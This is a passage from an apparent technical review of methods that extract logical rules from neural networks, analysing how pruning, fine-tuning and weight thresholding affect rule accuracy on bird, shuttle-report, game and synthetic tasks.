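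The pruned network was right on 96.3% of the training records and 100% of the test records. The training score is probably lower because Lu and colleagues had added a 5% perturbation to the training data. They say that accuracy was higher before pruning, but not by how much.

The results for their other problems suggest that the loss of accuracy was sometimes considerable. On five of the eight problems, the pruned network's training accuracy was between 90.1% and 91.9%, close to the floor, and Lu and colleagues confirm that the floor largely determined these scores. The loss carried over into the rules. For a more complicated definition of group A that also involved education, they extracted five rules and applied them to 10,000 new records. Two of the rules made no mistakes, but only 78% of the people the worst rule put into group A belonged there. A higher floor would have kept more links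 and probably given more accurate rules, but also longer ones.

NeuroRule restricts the activations of the hidden neurons to a few values but leaves the weights continuous, so a weight of 1.9 can still have less effect than a weight of 4. Thresholding in the semi-symbolic pipeline erases that difference, which makes the values of the weights after retraining much more important.

### Fine-tuning with the zeros frozen

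Baugh and colleagues added fine-tuning for real-world data, as a single stage after all the pruning. The model trains again on the same examples, but the training program keeps the pruned weights at zero. Otherwise they would start to change at the first update, because a connection can have a gradient even when its weight is zero. For the birds, Baugh and colleagues also put back an extra layer, used only in training, to ensure that the model outputs one species at a time.

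Fine-tuning can repair mistakes that pruning introduced, if the surviving connections are sufficient. Suppose an AND node has weights 4, 1.9 and 1.9 for a, b and c, so it computes "a AND (b OR c)". After another connection is pruned, the model gives wrong answers when a is true but only one of b and c is true. Retraining can raise the weights for b and c to 2.1. Both are then more than half the largest weight, so the node computes "a AND b AND c".

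Retraining can also restore safety margins. A test that only counts right and wrong answers treats an output of 0.05 as true, just like 0.95, so pruning may leave many outputs barely on the correct side of the boundary. The training loss is lower for outputs further from the boundary, so retraining tends to push them away from it. Fine-tuning cannot bring back a pruned connection, so if pruning has removed a fact that the model needs, the remaining facts have to substitute for it.

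### A loss that ignores the next step

An ordinary training loss compares the model's outputs with the correct answers. It doesn't measure the effect of the thresholding that follows, so fine-tuning can improve the continuous model without improving the rules.

The node from the last example shows how if we reverse the change. With weights 4, 2.1 and 2.1, it computes "a AND b AND c", and thresholding sets all three weights to 6 without changing the logic. If "a AND (b OR c)" fits the training data slightly better, fine-tuning can raise the model's score by lowering the two smaller weights to 1.9. But no cut-off preserves the improvement. A cut-off below 1.9 sets all three weights to 6, which gives "a AND b AND c" again, and a cut-off between 1.9 and 4 leaves only "a". If the OR layer has meanwhile adapted to the new behaviour, the rules may be worse than before fine-tuning.

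The published scores don't show how often this happens. Across the 13 bird and shuttle tasks, fine-tuning raised the test score in two, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in five, so it did not reliably help even the continuous model. Measuring its effect on the rules would require thresholding the same pruned model with and without fine-tuning, which Baugh and colleagues did not do. They skipped fine-tuning in some experiments with artificial data, but those used different tasks.

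A study of ordinary deep networks gives better evidence that retraining can make a network harder to read in true-or-false terms. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) trained networks on 20 known logical formulas with six to fourteen inputs and tried to recover the formulas. Each network had three hidden layers. With ten inputs, the layers had 20, 11 and 2 neurons, giving 446 connections including those to the two outputs. The networks saw every possible combination of inputs in training and learned all of them perfectly.

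González and colleagues then removed connections one at a time, retraining after each removal. A connection stayed out if accuracy returned to within one percentage point of the *original* level. To spread the removals over the network, they always chose the connection whose two neurons had lost the fewest connections so far. They tried each connection only once, because early trials had shown that a connection that could not be removed at one stage could rarely be removed later. In the same trials, some removals caused a steep fall in accuracy, but the network recovered with retraining. A procedure that measures accuracy immediately after each removal, like that of Baugh and colleagues, would reject those removals.

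Some of the networks also went through an earlier round of retraining that pushed the activations of the hidden neurons towards −1 or 1. González and colleagues call this polarisation. For each neuron they took the average size of its activation over the training data, m, and added a penalty to the loss:

0.99 × log(0.99 / m) + 0.01 × log(0.01 / (1 − m))

The penalty is 0 when m is 0.99, about 0.07 when m is 0.9 and about 0.64 when m is 0.5. They increased its influence step by step as long as accuracy held up, and kept it in the loss while pruning.

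González and colleagues extracted rules with DeepRED, which builds decision trees between neighbouring layers and combines them into rules from input to output. DeepRED can normally split a neuron's activation range at any point, or at several, giving conditions such as "the activation of this neuron is above 0.32". The researchers also tried a version with a single split at 0, which treats each neuron as true or false.

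Pruning alone removed a large share of the connections and made the rules between layers much more compact. When DeepRED could choose its own split points, the rules were about as accurate as those from the original networks, but with a single split at 0 they were clearly less accurate. González and colleagues conclude that the pruned networks had packed more information into fewer neurons, so it now mattered whether an activation was 0.3 or 0.8. Networks polarised before pruning kept considerably more of their connections, but a split at 0 was good enough for them.

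For one formula with six inputs, polarisation and pruning made the extracted rules easier to read. In the rules from the original network, one hidden neuron's state was defined by five alternatives, each with three or four conditions. After polarisation and pruning, no hidden neuron in the first layer needed more than two inputs.

González and colleagues also extracted rules using only part of the data and tested them on the rest. With a quarter of the combinations available, polarised and pruned networks with a single split per neuron gave better rules than C4.5 on 16 of 19 formulas. The networks had an advantage, because they had seen all the combinations in training, while C4.5 had seen only the quarter. However, networks without any retraining had the same advantage, and their rules were not significantly better than those of C4.5. For the parity function, which is true when an odd number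 of its eight inputs are true, no extracted rules did better than guessing on the combinations left out of the extraction.

These networks had ordinary neurons and lost information when their activations were rounded, whereas the semi-symbolic pipeline rounds weights. But the mechanism is consistent with the argument about the loss function. Retraining after pruning made use of the remaining graded values, which were then lost when activations were read as one of two values. Adding the penalty to the loss function largely prevented this but left the network less sparse. Some later methods apply the same idea to the weights, with loss terms that pull them towards fixed values.

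### Pruning again after thresholding

In their 2025 pipeline for games, Baugh and colleagues go straight from pruning to thresholding, without fine-tuning. They choose a cut-off that passes the same tests of the player's course or action probabilities, then prune again. They don't explain why they skip fine-tuning, but tests this strict leave little damage for retraining to repair.

The second round can remove connections that the first had to keep, because thresholding makes weak signals strong. Suppose two AND nodes are always true at the same time, but each outputs only 0.2 when true. An OR node has a weight of 3 for each of them and a weight of 4 for a third AND node, which is currently false. Its bias is 10 − 4 = 6, and its raw output is 0.6 + 0.6 − 4 + 6 = 3.2, so it counts as true. If pruning removes one of the two matching nodes, the bias falls to 7 − 4 = 3 and the raw output to 0.6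 − 4 + 3 = −0.4. The OR node would then count as false, so the first round has to keep both nodes.

After thresholding, all the weights are 6 and a true AND node outputs exactly 1. One of the matching nodes is now enough to make the OR node true, with a raw output of 6 − 6 + 6 = 6. The other node is a redundant rule, so the second round of pruning removes it. Ordinary retraining at this point would move the weights away from 6 and −6 again, but pruning only sets weights to zero, which still lets rules be read out.

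## Thresholding: forcing every weight to one of three values

Pruning tests the weights one at a time. Thresholding replaces all the weights that are left in a single step, using one number called the cut-off, written τ (tau). A weight w becomes

- 6 × sign(w) if |w| > τ,
- 0 otherwise,

where sign(w) is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. With a cut-off of 1, the weights 4.4, −3.9 and 0.7 become 6, −6 and 0. A cut-off of 0 keeps every non-zero weight, and a cut-off equal to the largest weight removes them all. The program then recomputes every bias, as in pruning.

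### Why 6

Within a single node, any positive number would work as well as 6. Doubling all the weights also doubles the bias, so the raw output keeps its sign. The number matters for the next layer because it determines how close tanh's outputs are to 1 or −1.

If thresholding used 1 instead of 6, an AND node with one unmet condition would have a raw output of −1, which tanh would turn into −0.76. An OR node with five such AND nodes as inputs would have a weighted sum of 5 × −0.76 = −3.8 and a bias of 5 − 1 = 4. Its raw output would be 0.2, so it would count as true although all five inputs are false.

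With weights of 3, tanh gives −0.995, and the same mistake requires 203 false inputs. The largest bird model has 600 AND nodes, so it could still make the mistake. With weights of 6, as calculated earlier, the mistake requires more than 80,000 false inputs.

### Searching for the cut-off

A program finds the cut-off by trying many values and measuring the result of each, because no formula gives the right one. Cingillioglu and Russo sweep from the size of the smallest weight to that of the largest, checking performance much as they do when pruning. For the bird and shuttle tasks, Baugh and colleagues choose the cut-off with the best score on the validation set. In games, the tests from pruning replace this score.

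The sweep takes little computation because only the order of the weights by size matters. Raising the cut-off changes nothing until it reaches the size of the next weight, which then becomes 0. A network with 20 weights of different sizes therefore has at most 21 thresholded versions. If the program could keep or drop each weight separately, there would be about a million. The sweep can't produce most of these, because no cut-off can keep a small weight and drop a larger one.

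This restriction is serious because thresholding usually applies the same cut-off to every node in both layers, even though weights in different nodes are on different scales. In a node with only one input, a weight of 0.5 is enough to pass on the input's truth value. In an AND node whose other weight is 5, the same weight has no effect on whether the node is true. A cut-off of 0.4 keeps both 0.5 weights and so adds an irrelevant condition to the AND node, while a cut-off of 0.6 drops both and removes the first node's only input.

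### Reading out the rules

Once every weight is 6, −6 or 0, a program can translate the nodes one by one without any further measurement. It starts with the AND layer, giving each node a name, such as `conj_3`, and a rule with that name as its head. The rule's body lists the inputs with non-zero weights, with "not" before each input whose weight is −6.

The program then processes the OR layer, where each node stands for a class, a label or an action. It writes a separate rule for each non-zero weight of an OR node, and all of that node's rules have the same head.

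The corridor game with eleven cells shows both steps. This is the program that Baugh and colleagues extracted:

`conj_3 :- not in_s_5, not in_s_6, not in_s_7.`

`action(left) :- conj_3.`

`action(right) :- not conj_3.`

The AND node had a weight of −6 for cells 5, 6 and 7 and 0 for the other eight cells. The OR node for "left" had a weight of 6 for this AND node, and the OR node for "right" had −6. Since the two actions depend on the same AND node with opposite signs, exactly one of them is true in every cell.

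If the best policy involves chance, Baugh and colleagues threshold only the AND layer. The OR layer keeps its continuous weights, which determine the probabilities of the actions. The program first merges AND nodes that have the same rule. It then runs through the possible inputs and records which combinations of true and false AND nodes occur. For each combination, it calculates the action probabilities and writes them into the head of a ProbLog rule. In blackjack, the 37 AND nodes could form 137 billion combinations, but only 201 needed a rule.

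### When unequal conditions become equal

In 2023, Baugh and colleagues called thresholding the bottleneck of their pipeline. They later traced the problem to the sizes of the weights. In the trained network, a condition with a weight of 6 counts three times as much as one with a weight of 2, but every condition that survives thresholding counts the same.

Baugh and colleagues demonstrate this with the AND node from earlier whose weights for the facts a₁ to a₅ are −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Besides "not a₁" and "not a₅", it requires any two of the three middle conditions (not a₂, not a₃, a₄). That makes it true for four of the 32 combinations of facts: one that meets all three middle conditions and three that meet exactly two. Here is what each possible cut-off does to it:

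| Cut-off | New weights | Combinations for which the node is true | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | −6, −6, −6, 6, −6 | 1 | 3 |
| from 2 to just below 6 | −6, 0, 0, 0, −6 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |

A low cut-off makes the three weak conditions as strong as the other two. The rule then requires all five conditions and misses the three combinations that meet only two of the weak ones. A higher cut-off removes the weak conditions, so the rule becomes "not a₁ and not a₅", which is also true for four combinations where the trained node is false.

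The first option has the fewest errors if all 32 combinations are equally common, but they rarely are in real data. If most of the validation examples for which the node is true meet exactly two of the middle conditions, the strict rule misses all of those examples, so the sweep may select the loose rule.

Another round of pruning can correct some of the errors. Cingillioglu and Russo included one in *pix2rule* to remove what they call "wrongly amplified weights". If pruning removes a₄ from the strict rule, the rule becomes "not a₁, not a₂, not a₃ and not a₅". This is true for two combinations, both correct, so the errors fall from three to two. No cut-off could have produced this rule, because the three middle weights are the same size.

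No single AND can eliminate the errors. The trained node can be true when any one of the middle conditions is unmet, so a correct rule could not require any of them. But the rule that requires none of them is the loose rule, which makes four errors.

A node like this is *entangled*, meaning that no single AND or OR reproduces its true-or-false behaviour. We can split it into several rules instead, in this case three.

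An AND node fires when its unmet conditions have a total weight of less than half its largest weight. Call a weight small if its size is below that half. If the sizes of the small weights add up to less than half the largest weight, they can never change the output, and the node is an ordinary AND of its larger weights. If they add up to half or more, the node is entangled, because it can fire with any one of the small conditions unmet but not with all of them unmet. In the example, half the largest weight is 3 and the three small weights add up to 6, so the node is entangled.

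For an OR node, a weight is small if it is at most half the largest weight, and the node is entangled if its small weights add up to more than half the largest weight. Both tests assume that the inputs are exactly true or false.

A node that is not entangled always has a suitable cut-off, just below half its largest weight. Thresholding can still give the wrong result for that node if the rest of the network requires a different cut-off.

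### How common entangled nodes are

Baugh and colleagues report that entangled nodes often occur in trained models, even when the training loss includes a penalty that pulls weights towards 0, 6 or −6. In the rule lists they print, five of the 16 remaining AND nodes needed more than one rule in a model trained to evaluate cars, but only one of 47 did in a model trained to identify types of forest cover.

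Some tasks make entangled nodes likely. In a data set on the cell cycle of budding yeast, the model predicts which genes will be active at the next time step. The rules for one gene amount to "at least two of a₁, a₂ and not a₈". A network can represent this with an entangled AND node for "a₁ AND (a₂ OR not a₈)" and an ordinary one for "a₂ AND not a₈". Thresholding would stop the entangled node from representing its formula correctly.

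OR nodes can be entangled too. Cingillioglu and Russo trained a network to decide whether a picture shows an object between two identical ones. After pruning, its output node had five non-zero weights: 7.45, 1.75, −1.72, 1.56 and −1.46. With true-or-false inputs, the node is true if the weights of the conditions that are met, ignoring signs, add up to more than half the largest weight, which is 3.725. Any three of the four smaller weights add up to more than that, but no two do, so the node is true if its strongest condition is met or if at least three of the four weaker ones are.

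No cut-off preserves this behaviour. A cut-off below 1.46 would let any of the five conditions make the node true. Cingillioglu and Russo's cut-off kept only the strongest condition, and accuracy on the test pictures fell from 0.991 to 0.942. Changes in the AND layer may account for part of that drop.

### Two actions at once

Amplifying a weak condition adds an extra condition to the node. This makes a node in the AND layer harder to satisfy, so the rule misses cases, while a node in the OR layer becomes easier to satisfy, so the rule applies where it should not.

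Baugh and colleagues found an OR node of this kind in Door Corridor, the three-door game described earlier. They trained the network several times, and 26 of the trained networks could finish the game. Thresholding ruined only one of these. The network had learned its own true-or-false facts from the squares in front of the player, and these were its weights and the rules extracted with a cut-off of 0:

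| Node | Trained weights | Rules after thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 3.03 for a₇ | c₀ if a₇ |
| c₇ | 0.56 for a₁₃ | c₇ if a₁₃ |
| c₉ | −1.56 for a₂ | c₉ if not a₂ |
| c₁₁ | −1.05 for a₉ | c₁₁ if not a₉ |
| turn right | 4.58 for c₀ | turn right if c₀ |
| go forward | −3.48 for c₉ | go forward if not c₉ |
| toggle a door | 1.29 for c₇, 0.76 for c₉, 4.33 for c₁₁ | toggle if c₇; toggle if c₉; toggle if c₁₁ |

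Consider a state where a₇ and a₉ are true and a₂ and a₁₃ are false. In the trained network, only "turn right" is true. The inputs to the toggle node are −0.51 from c₇, 0.92 from c₉ and −0.78 from c₁₁. Its bias is 6.38 − 4.33 = 2.05, so its raw output is

1.29 × (−0.51) + 0.76 × 0.92 + 4.33 × (−0.78) + 2.05 = −1.29

which counts as false. The only true input is c₉, and its weight of 0.76 is far too small to make the node true alone. After thresholding, all three weights are 6, the bias is 12 and the inputs are −1, 1 and −1. The raw output is now −6 + 6 − 6 + 12 = 6, which counts as true. The player is supposed to turn right and toggle a door at the same time.

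The problem also occurs in other states. Substituting the AND nodes into the other rules gives "go forward if a₂" and "toggle if not a₂". One of these two actions is therefore always true, so "turn right" can never be the only true action. The game starts with a right turn, so the rules fail at the first move.

The toggle node is not entangled by the test for OR nodes. Its two small weights add up to 2.05, just under half of 4.33, so with inputs that are exactly true or false it would pass on the truth value of c₁₁. A higher cut-off, such as 0.8, would produce that rule. It removes the connection from c₉ to the toggle node, as well as c₇, whose only weight is 0.56, and the player no longer toggles by mistake.

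Baugh and colleagues don't explain why no other cut-off worked for this network, but the trained weights suggest a possible reason. If c₇ and c₉ are both true and c₁₁ is false, the node's actual inputs are 0.51, 0.92 and −0.78. Its raw output is then about 0.02, close enough to 0 that rounding in the published weights could change the sign. If the output is positive, the trained network toggles in such a state, but a network with a cut-off of 0.8 does not. With inputs of exactly 1, 1 and −1, the trained weights would give −0.23, which is clearly false.

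### Information in the in-between values

In that calculation, the answer may depend on c₁₁ being −0.78 instead of −1. The OR layer can learn to use the difference between a clear "false" from an AND node and a near miss. Thresholding can also change the logic by removing this difference, because it makes every AND node strictly true or false.

Baugh and colleagues call the combination of this problem with entangled AND nodes "nested entanglement". Their example has two AND nodes, here called A and B, that receive the same five facts:

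- A has weights −1.33, 0, 0, 1.01 and −1.44. All its non-zero weights are more than half the largest, so it is an ordinary AND, "not a₁, a₄ and not a₅".
- B has weights −2.02, −0.79, −0.79, 0.71 and −1.52. It is entangled, and its logic is the same as that of the node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6.

An OR node has a weight of 3.43 for A and 1.28 for B, which gives it a bias of 1.28. Suppose that all five facts are false. A is false, but only because a₄ is, so its raw output is just −0.58 and its output −0.523. B is true, with an output of 0.537. The OR node's raw output is

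3.43 × (−0.523) + 1.28 × 0.537 + 1.28 = 0.17

which counts as true. If A and B were exactly −1 and 1, it would be −3.43 + 1.28 + 1.28 = −0.87, which counts as false. A and B have the same truth values in both calculations, and the OR node has the same weights, but the answer is different.

Checking all 32 combinations shows that the OR node is true whenever A or B is true. B makes a difference only when all five facts are false, because that is the only combination where B is true and A is not. B's weight is large enough to matter there, even though 1.28 is less than half of 3.43, because A is never strongly false when B is true.

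The right rule for this OR node is therefore "A or B", which requires a cut-off below 1.28. In Door Corridor, keeping a weak connection of the same kind caused the error. Whether an OR node's weak connections matter depends on both its weights and the values its inputs actually take.

Even treating this OR node correctly would not fix the whole example. A second OR node has a weight of 3.56 for B and 0 for A, so it copies B's value. B is entangled, and every cut-off makes it wrong for some combinations.

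Baugh and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes the outputs of AND nodes towards 1 and −1, but it does not guarantee that they reach those values. They also tried splitting OR nodes into several rules as if the nodes' inputs were strictly true or false. In their experiments, this worked less well than thresholding the nodes.

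## Accuracy measured after each stage

An entangled node does little harm if the inputs that expose it are rare. To find out what each stage costs in practice, researchers score the same model on the same test data after every stage. Cingillioglu and Russo did this for the *pix2rule* network that looks for an object between two identical ones:

| Stage | Test accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| trained | 0.996 | |
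| pruned | 0.991 | −0.005 |
| thresholded | 0.942 | −0.049 |
| pruned again | 0.938 | −0.004 |

Thresholding accounts for 0.049 of the 0.058 total loss in accuracy, or about 84%. The final rules still classify about 94% of the pictures correctly, but they make 62 mistakes per 1,000 pictures, compared with 4 for the trained network.

Because the network is rarely wrong, the fidelity of the rules must be close to their accuracy. Fidelity is at most 94.2%, because the rules are 5.8 points less accurate than the network. It is at least 93.4%, which it would equal if the network and the rules never misclassified the same picture.

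### Graphs, noise and pictures

Cingillioglu and Russo also set tasks in which the facts were given. The network received a list of true-or-false facts describing a graph (a set of points with connections between them) and had to decide whether the graph contained a particular pattern. The pipeline reduced accuracy very little on these tasks, and the extracted rules had accuracies of 0.99 to 1.00.

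Adding random errors to the input facts changed the results. With 15% noise on the easy set of graphs, the network's accuracy was 0.895 and the rules' accuracy was 1.000. Noise probably leaves a trained network with many small weights that fit chance patterns in the training data. Pruning and thresholding delete such weights, which can leave exactly the rule that produced the labels. The rules' fidelity to the network is only 89.5% because they give the correct answer in the cases the network gets wrong.

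With 30% noise on the hard set, accuracy fell from 0.865 to 0.743. So the same procedure can remove either noise from a network or part of what it has learned, and only a score on held-out data distinguishes the two cases.

Pictures were harder, because the network had to learn the facts as well as the rules. In many runs, accuracy fell to chance level after extraction. The rules consistently stayed accurate only when the network's own accuracy had reached about 0.99. This may be because a less accurate network still has many AND nodes and facts with values near the middle of the range, where rounding changes the answer.

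Even when the rules were accurate, they were hard to interpret. Cingillioglu and Russo found that the facts the network had learned did not match any concept visible in the pictures. A rule such as "yes if fact 3 and not fact 7" is exact logic, but it explains little if nobody can say what facts 3 and 7 are.

Learned facts can sometimes be given readable names. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) describes an experiment on three-by-three boards in which handwritten digits stood for X, O and blank. An image network had three output units for each cell. After training, the researchers checked whether each unit responded consistently to one of the three symbols, named it accordingly and used the names in the extracted formulas. This worked under favourable conditions, since the network had as many units per cell as there were symbols to recognise.

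The researchers trained each model 30 times and scored the formulas separately from the networks. DLN, a rival logic network, failed when they made its values discrete, and another, MLLP/CRS, produced less accurate rules than their own model. The version of their model that learns formulas in disjunctive normal form consistently outperformed all the others, and in four runs it found a completely correct formula.

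### Up to 200 species of birds

The most detailed stage-by-stage scores come from the 2023 paper by Baugh and colleagues, who tested how the pipeline performs as the task grows. They used the first 3, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50 and 100 species of the bird collection, and then all 200. The model always had three AND nodes per species. They kept an attribute only if it was typical of a minimum number of species, from one in the smallest task to ten in the largest. This reduced the original 312 attributes to between 34 and 112.

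By arg max, every trained model had an accuracy of 1.000. These are the Jaccard scores, which also penalise extra species:

| Species | Birds | Attributes | Trained | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Thresholded | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 178 | 34 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 543 | 41 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 837 | 40 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
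| 20 | 1,115 | 48 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1,402 | 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 2,889 | 61 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.641 | 0.636 |
| 100 | 5,864 | 82 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.630 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 11,788 | 112 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The pipeline loses no accuracy with up to 20 species. With 200 species, the network still has almost all its accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning, but loses most of it when thresholded.

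Baugh and colleagues computed the shared attributes of each species from the training set and used them for the validation and test sets too. They call this an odd decision, but they followed an earlier paper on the same birds to keep the comparison fair. The 200-species model therefore has only 200 different inputs to classify, however many birds are in the test set, and it saw all of them in training. Its scores measure how well each stage preserves what the network has learned, but they don't measure accuracy on new kinds of birds.

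This also makes the scores easier to interpret, because they are roughly averages over species. A score of 0.225 could mean that the rules are entirely right about 45 species and entirely wrong about the other 155, or that they assign every bird its correct species plus three or four wrong ones.

A different cut-off would probably not have helped, because the sweep had already picked the best one for the validation birds, which the network cannot distinguish from the test birds. Unless the sweep skipped a better value, 0.225 is about the best any single cut-off could do for this network.

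The trained network is always right, so the rules' score against the true species is also their score against the network's answers. Each exact match adds a full point to the average, so the rules can exactly match the network's answer for at most 22.5% of the test birds.

### Dividing the loss between the stages

At 200 species, the score falls by 0.775 from the trained network to the rules. Pruning accounts for 1.000 − 0.967 = 0.033, fine-tuning for 0.967 − 0.948 = 0.019 and thresholding for 0.948 − 0.225 = 0.723. Dividing each by 0.775 gives its share. The same calculation for the other tasks with a loss gives this table, where a negative share means that the stage raised the score:

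| Species | Total loss | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Thresholding | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.067 | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.364 | 5% | 2% | 92% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 9% | −3% | 95% | −1% |
| 200 | 0.775 | 4% | 2% | 93% | 0% |

Thresholding accounts for more than nine tenths of the loss every time. But running the stages in a different order can change these shares without changing the final rules. In the earlier AND node with weights 4, 1.9 and 0.3, pruning the 0.3 reduces "a AND (b OR c)" to "a". A cut-off of 2 then changes nothing, so all of the loss is attributed to pruning. If thresholding with the same cut-off comes first, it removes both small weights, and pruning changes nothing. The node still computes "a", but all of the loss is now attributed to thresholding.

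Pruning can skip any removal that lowers accuracy too much, which limits the loss from each single step. Thresholding, however, has to convert every weight, and the program uses the best cut-off even if it scores badly. If pruning had to reach a fixed number of connections, it might account for a much larger share of the lost accuracy.

Replacing the fine-tuned network's weights by 6, −6 and 0 reduced accuracy from 0.948 to 0.225, even though the network had the right connections for nearly all the species. The main reason is that exactly one species must be true for each bird, and this constraint is harder to preserve when there are more species.

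The small differences between the thresholded network and the rules are puzzling, because read-out is supposed to be exact. Baugh and colleagues do not explain them. One possible cause is that thresholding left some AND nodes with no inputs, a case that the proof of exact read-out does not cover. The largest difference on the birds is 0.005.

### One run per task

Each row of the bird results comes from a single training run, and all the runs used the same random seed. The scores after thresholding are almost equal for 50 and 100 species, at 0.641 and 0.630, and then drop to 0.225. One run per row is not enough to tell whether the loss levels off between 50 and 100 species or the network for 50 scored low by chance.

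Later results show that the loss from thresholding can vary widely between training runs. In 2025, Baugh and colleagues trained their models 5 to 18 times on each of ten other data sets, and thresholding lowered the average F1 score on all ten. On a set of mushroom descriptions, the average loss was 0.316, with a standard error of 0.099 over 16 runs. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 between runs, so some networks must have lost very little and others most of their score.

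The general pattern in the bird results is too strong to be chance. Four tasks with up to 20 species had no loss, and three tasks with 50 or more lost over a third of their score. The exact figures, including the 93%, could easily differ with another seed.

### Reports with several labels

The space shuttle reports have no rule that exactly one label must be true. The full collection has 28,596 reports, 500 possible words and 22 types of anomaly. The network receives only whether each word occurs in the report. Baugh and colleagues kept the words with enough mutual information, a measure of how much the presence or absence of a word reduces uncertainty about the labels. As with the birds, they used three AND nodes per label and one run per task. This time the score is macro F1, and the rules always had the same score as the thresholded network:

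| Labels | Reports | Words | Trained | Pruned | Fine-tuned | Thresholded and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,947 | 59 | 0.745 | 0.764 | 0.739 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 18,565 | 60 | 0.615 | 0.649 | 0.648 | 0.635 |
| 10 | 21,454 | 34 | 0.391 | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.362 |
| 15 | 24,318 | 80 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 22 | 28,538 | 103 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.094 |

With 3 and 5 labels, the rules did slightly better than the trained network. Pruning raised the score by 0.019 with 3 labels and 0.034 with 5. Pruning rejects a removal only if the removal does harm, so it keeps any that help. Removing connections that fit chance patterns in the training reports can improve the score on new reports, and the test reports, unlike the birds, are new to the model.

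With 15 labels, the rules scored 0.080 lower than the trained network, a 45% drop. This contradicts Baugh and colleagues' conclusion that the rules perform much like the network. Pruning lowered the score by 0.034, fine-tuning by 0.043 and thresholding by only 0.003. Thresholding accounts for 4% of the loss in this task, compared with 93% in another.

A few labels could account for the whole drop in macro F1, because it weights every label equally. The labels' F1 scores add up to 2.66 for the trained network and 1.46 for the rules. If two labels with an F1 of 0.6 each dropped to 0 and the others stayed the same, the total would fall by the same 1.2. Pruning can also remove a weak label without exceeding its tolerance. With 15 labels and a tolerance of 0.005, it can delete every connection to a label whose F1 is at most 0.075, because this lowers the average by no more than 0.005.

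With 22 labels, the rules and the trained network both have a macro F1 of 0.094, but this is weak evidence that the pipeline preserves accuracy. A model would get the same score with an F1 of 0.69 on three labels and 0 on the other 19. The network's score had already collapsed during training, as delta rose, while an ordinary network of the same size reached 0.545. The later steps could therefore lower it only slightly. Equal scores also don't show that the rules reproduce the network's behaviour, because the two could have the same macro F1 while finding different labels.

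The same thing happened with a weak model for birds. Baugh and colleagues trained a plain neural DNF model on ten species, without the extra layer that makes the model output one species at a time. With a loss that treats each species as a separate yes-or-no question, the model had a Jaccard score of only 0.417, and its rules scored 0.433. Judged only by the change in score, this extraction looks better than the one for 25 species, where the rules scored 0.933.

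The tasks with 3 and 5 labels are better evidence that thresholding can be harmless, because those networks had learned something worth preserving. But these tasks are small, and the bird models with few species also lost no accuracy.

### Artificial data with known rules

A fairer comparison needs networks that start out equally accurate and have the same number of outputs. An appendix to the 2023 paper comes close. Baugh and colleagues generated random sets of rules and used each set to label 10,000 examples without noise. They trained on 6,400 examples, kept 1,600 for validation and tested on 2,000. In two of the four data sets, exactly one class was true for each example, and in the other two, any number of labels could be true. They did not fine-tune these models.

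| Data | Score | Trained | Pruned | Thresholded | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 classes, exactly one true | Jaccard | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| 25 classes, exactly one true | Jaccard | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.227 | 0.226 |
| 3 labels, any number true | macro F1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 25 labels, any number true | macro F1 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

All four networks were nearly perfect before pruning. Thresholding had opposite effects on the two with 25 outputs. When exactly one class had to be true, it lowered the score by 0.764, which was 99% of the total loss. When any number of labels could be true, it raised the score by 0.020 and recovered more than half of what pruning had lost. This second network's small overall loss can't be explained by a low starting score.

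The two scores are different measures, but that alone doesn't explain the gap. Suppose the rules for the 25 classes gave the right answer for 22.7% of the examples and no answer for the rest, with the mistakes spread evenly over the classes. Precision would be 1 and recall 0.227, so macro F1 would be about 0.37. If the rules instead always included the right class but added three or four wrong ones, recall would be 1 and precision about 0.23, so macro F1 would again be about 0.37, still far below 0.987.

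The other differences are harder to exclude. The data sets came from different random rules, and the models with exclusive classes trained with an extra layer. The experiment is therefore suggestive but not a clean test of the requirement's effect. It would be more convincing with many random sets of rules for each row instead of one.

Accuracy after thresholding depends on more than the number of classes. The thresholded network scored 0.935 with 25 bird species but 0.227 with 25 artificial classes. The most likely reason is that the bird model only has to get 25 different inputs right. The artificial test set has 2,000 examples, probably with many different combinations of facts for each class, so a distorted rule has many more chances to give a wrong answer. Most real data are more like the artificial examples in this respect, so the bird results may overstate how many classes the pipeline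 can handle.

Accuracy on the bird images collapsed even without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause, though it may have made the loss worse.

### Other ways to get rules from the same data

Converting a network into rules can lower its accuracy, so the result should be compared with methods that produce rules directly. Baugh and colleagues compared their method with the symbolic learner FastLAS and with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to reach an answer, so each path through the tree can serve as a rule. It also assigns exactly one species to each bird, so its Jaccard score equals its accuracy.

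| Species | Extracted rules | FastLAS | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 0.933 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.636 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 0.225 | out of memory | 1.000 |

On the bird data, the neural pipeline's rules were never more accurate than a decision tree, and they beat FastLAS only where FastLAS did not finish. Before it searches for rules, FastLAS has to compute a set of candidates that is certain to contain the best solution, and for 200 species this set did not fit into memory. Baugh and colleagues claim that their model scales better, and the trained network does have a perfect score at 200 species, but that score does not carry over to the rules extracted from it.

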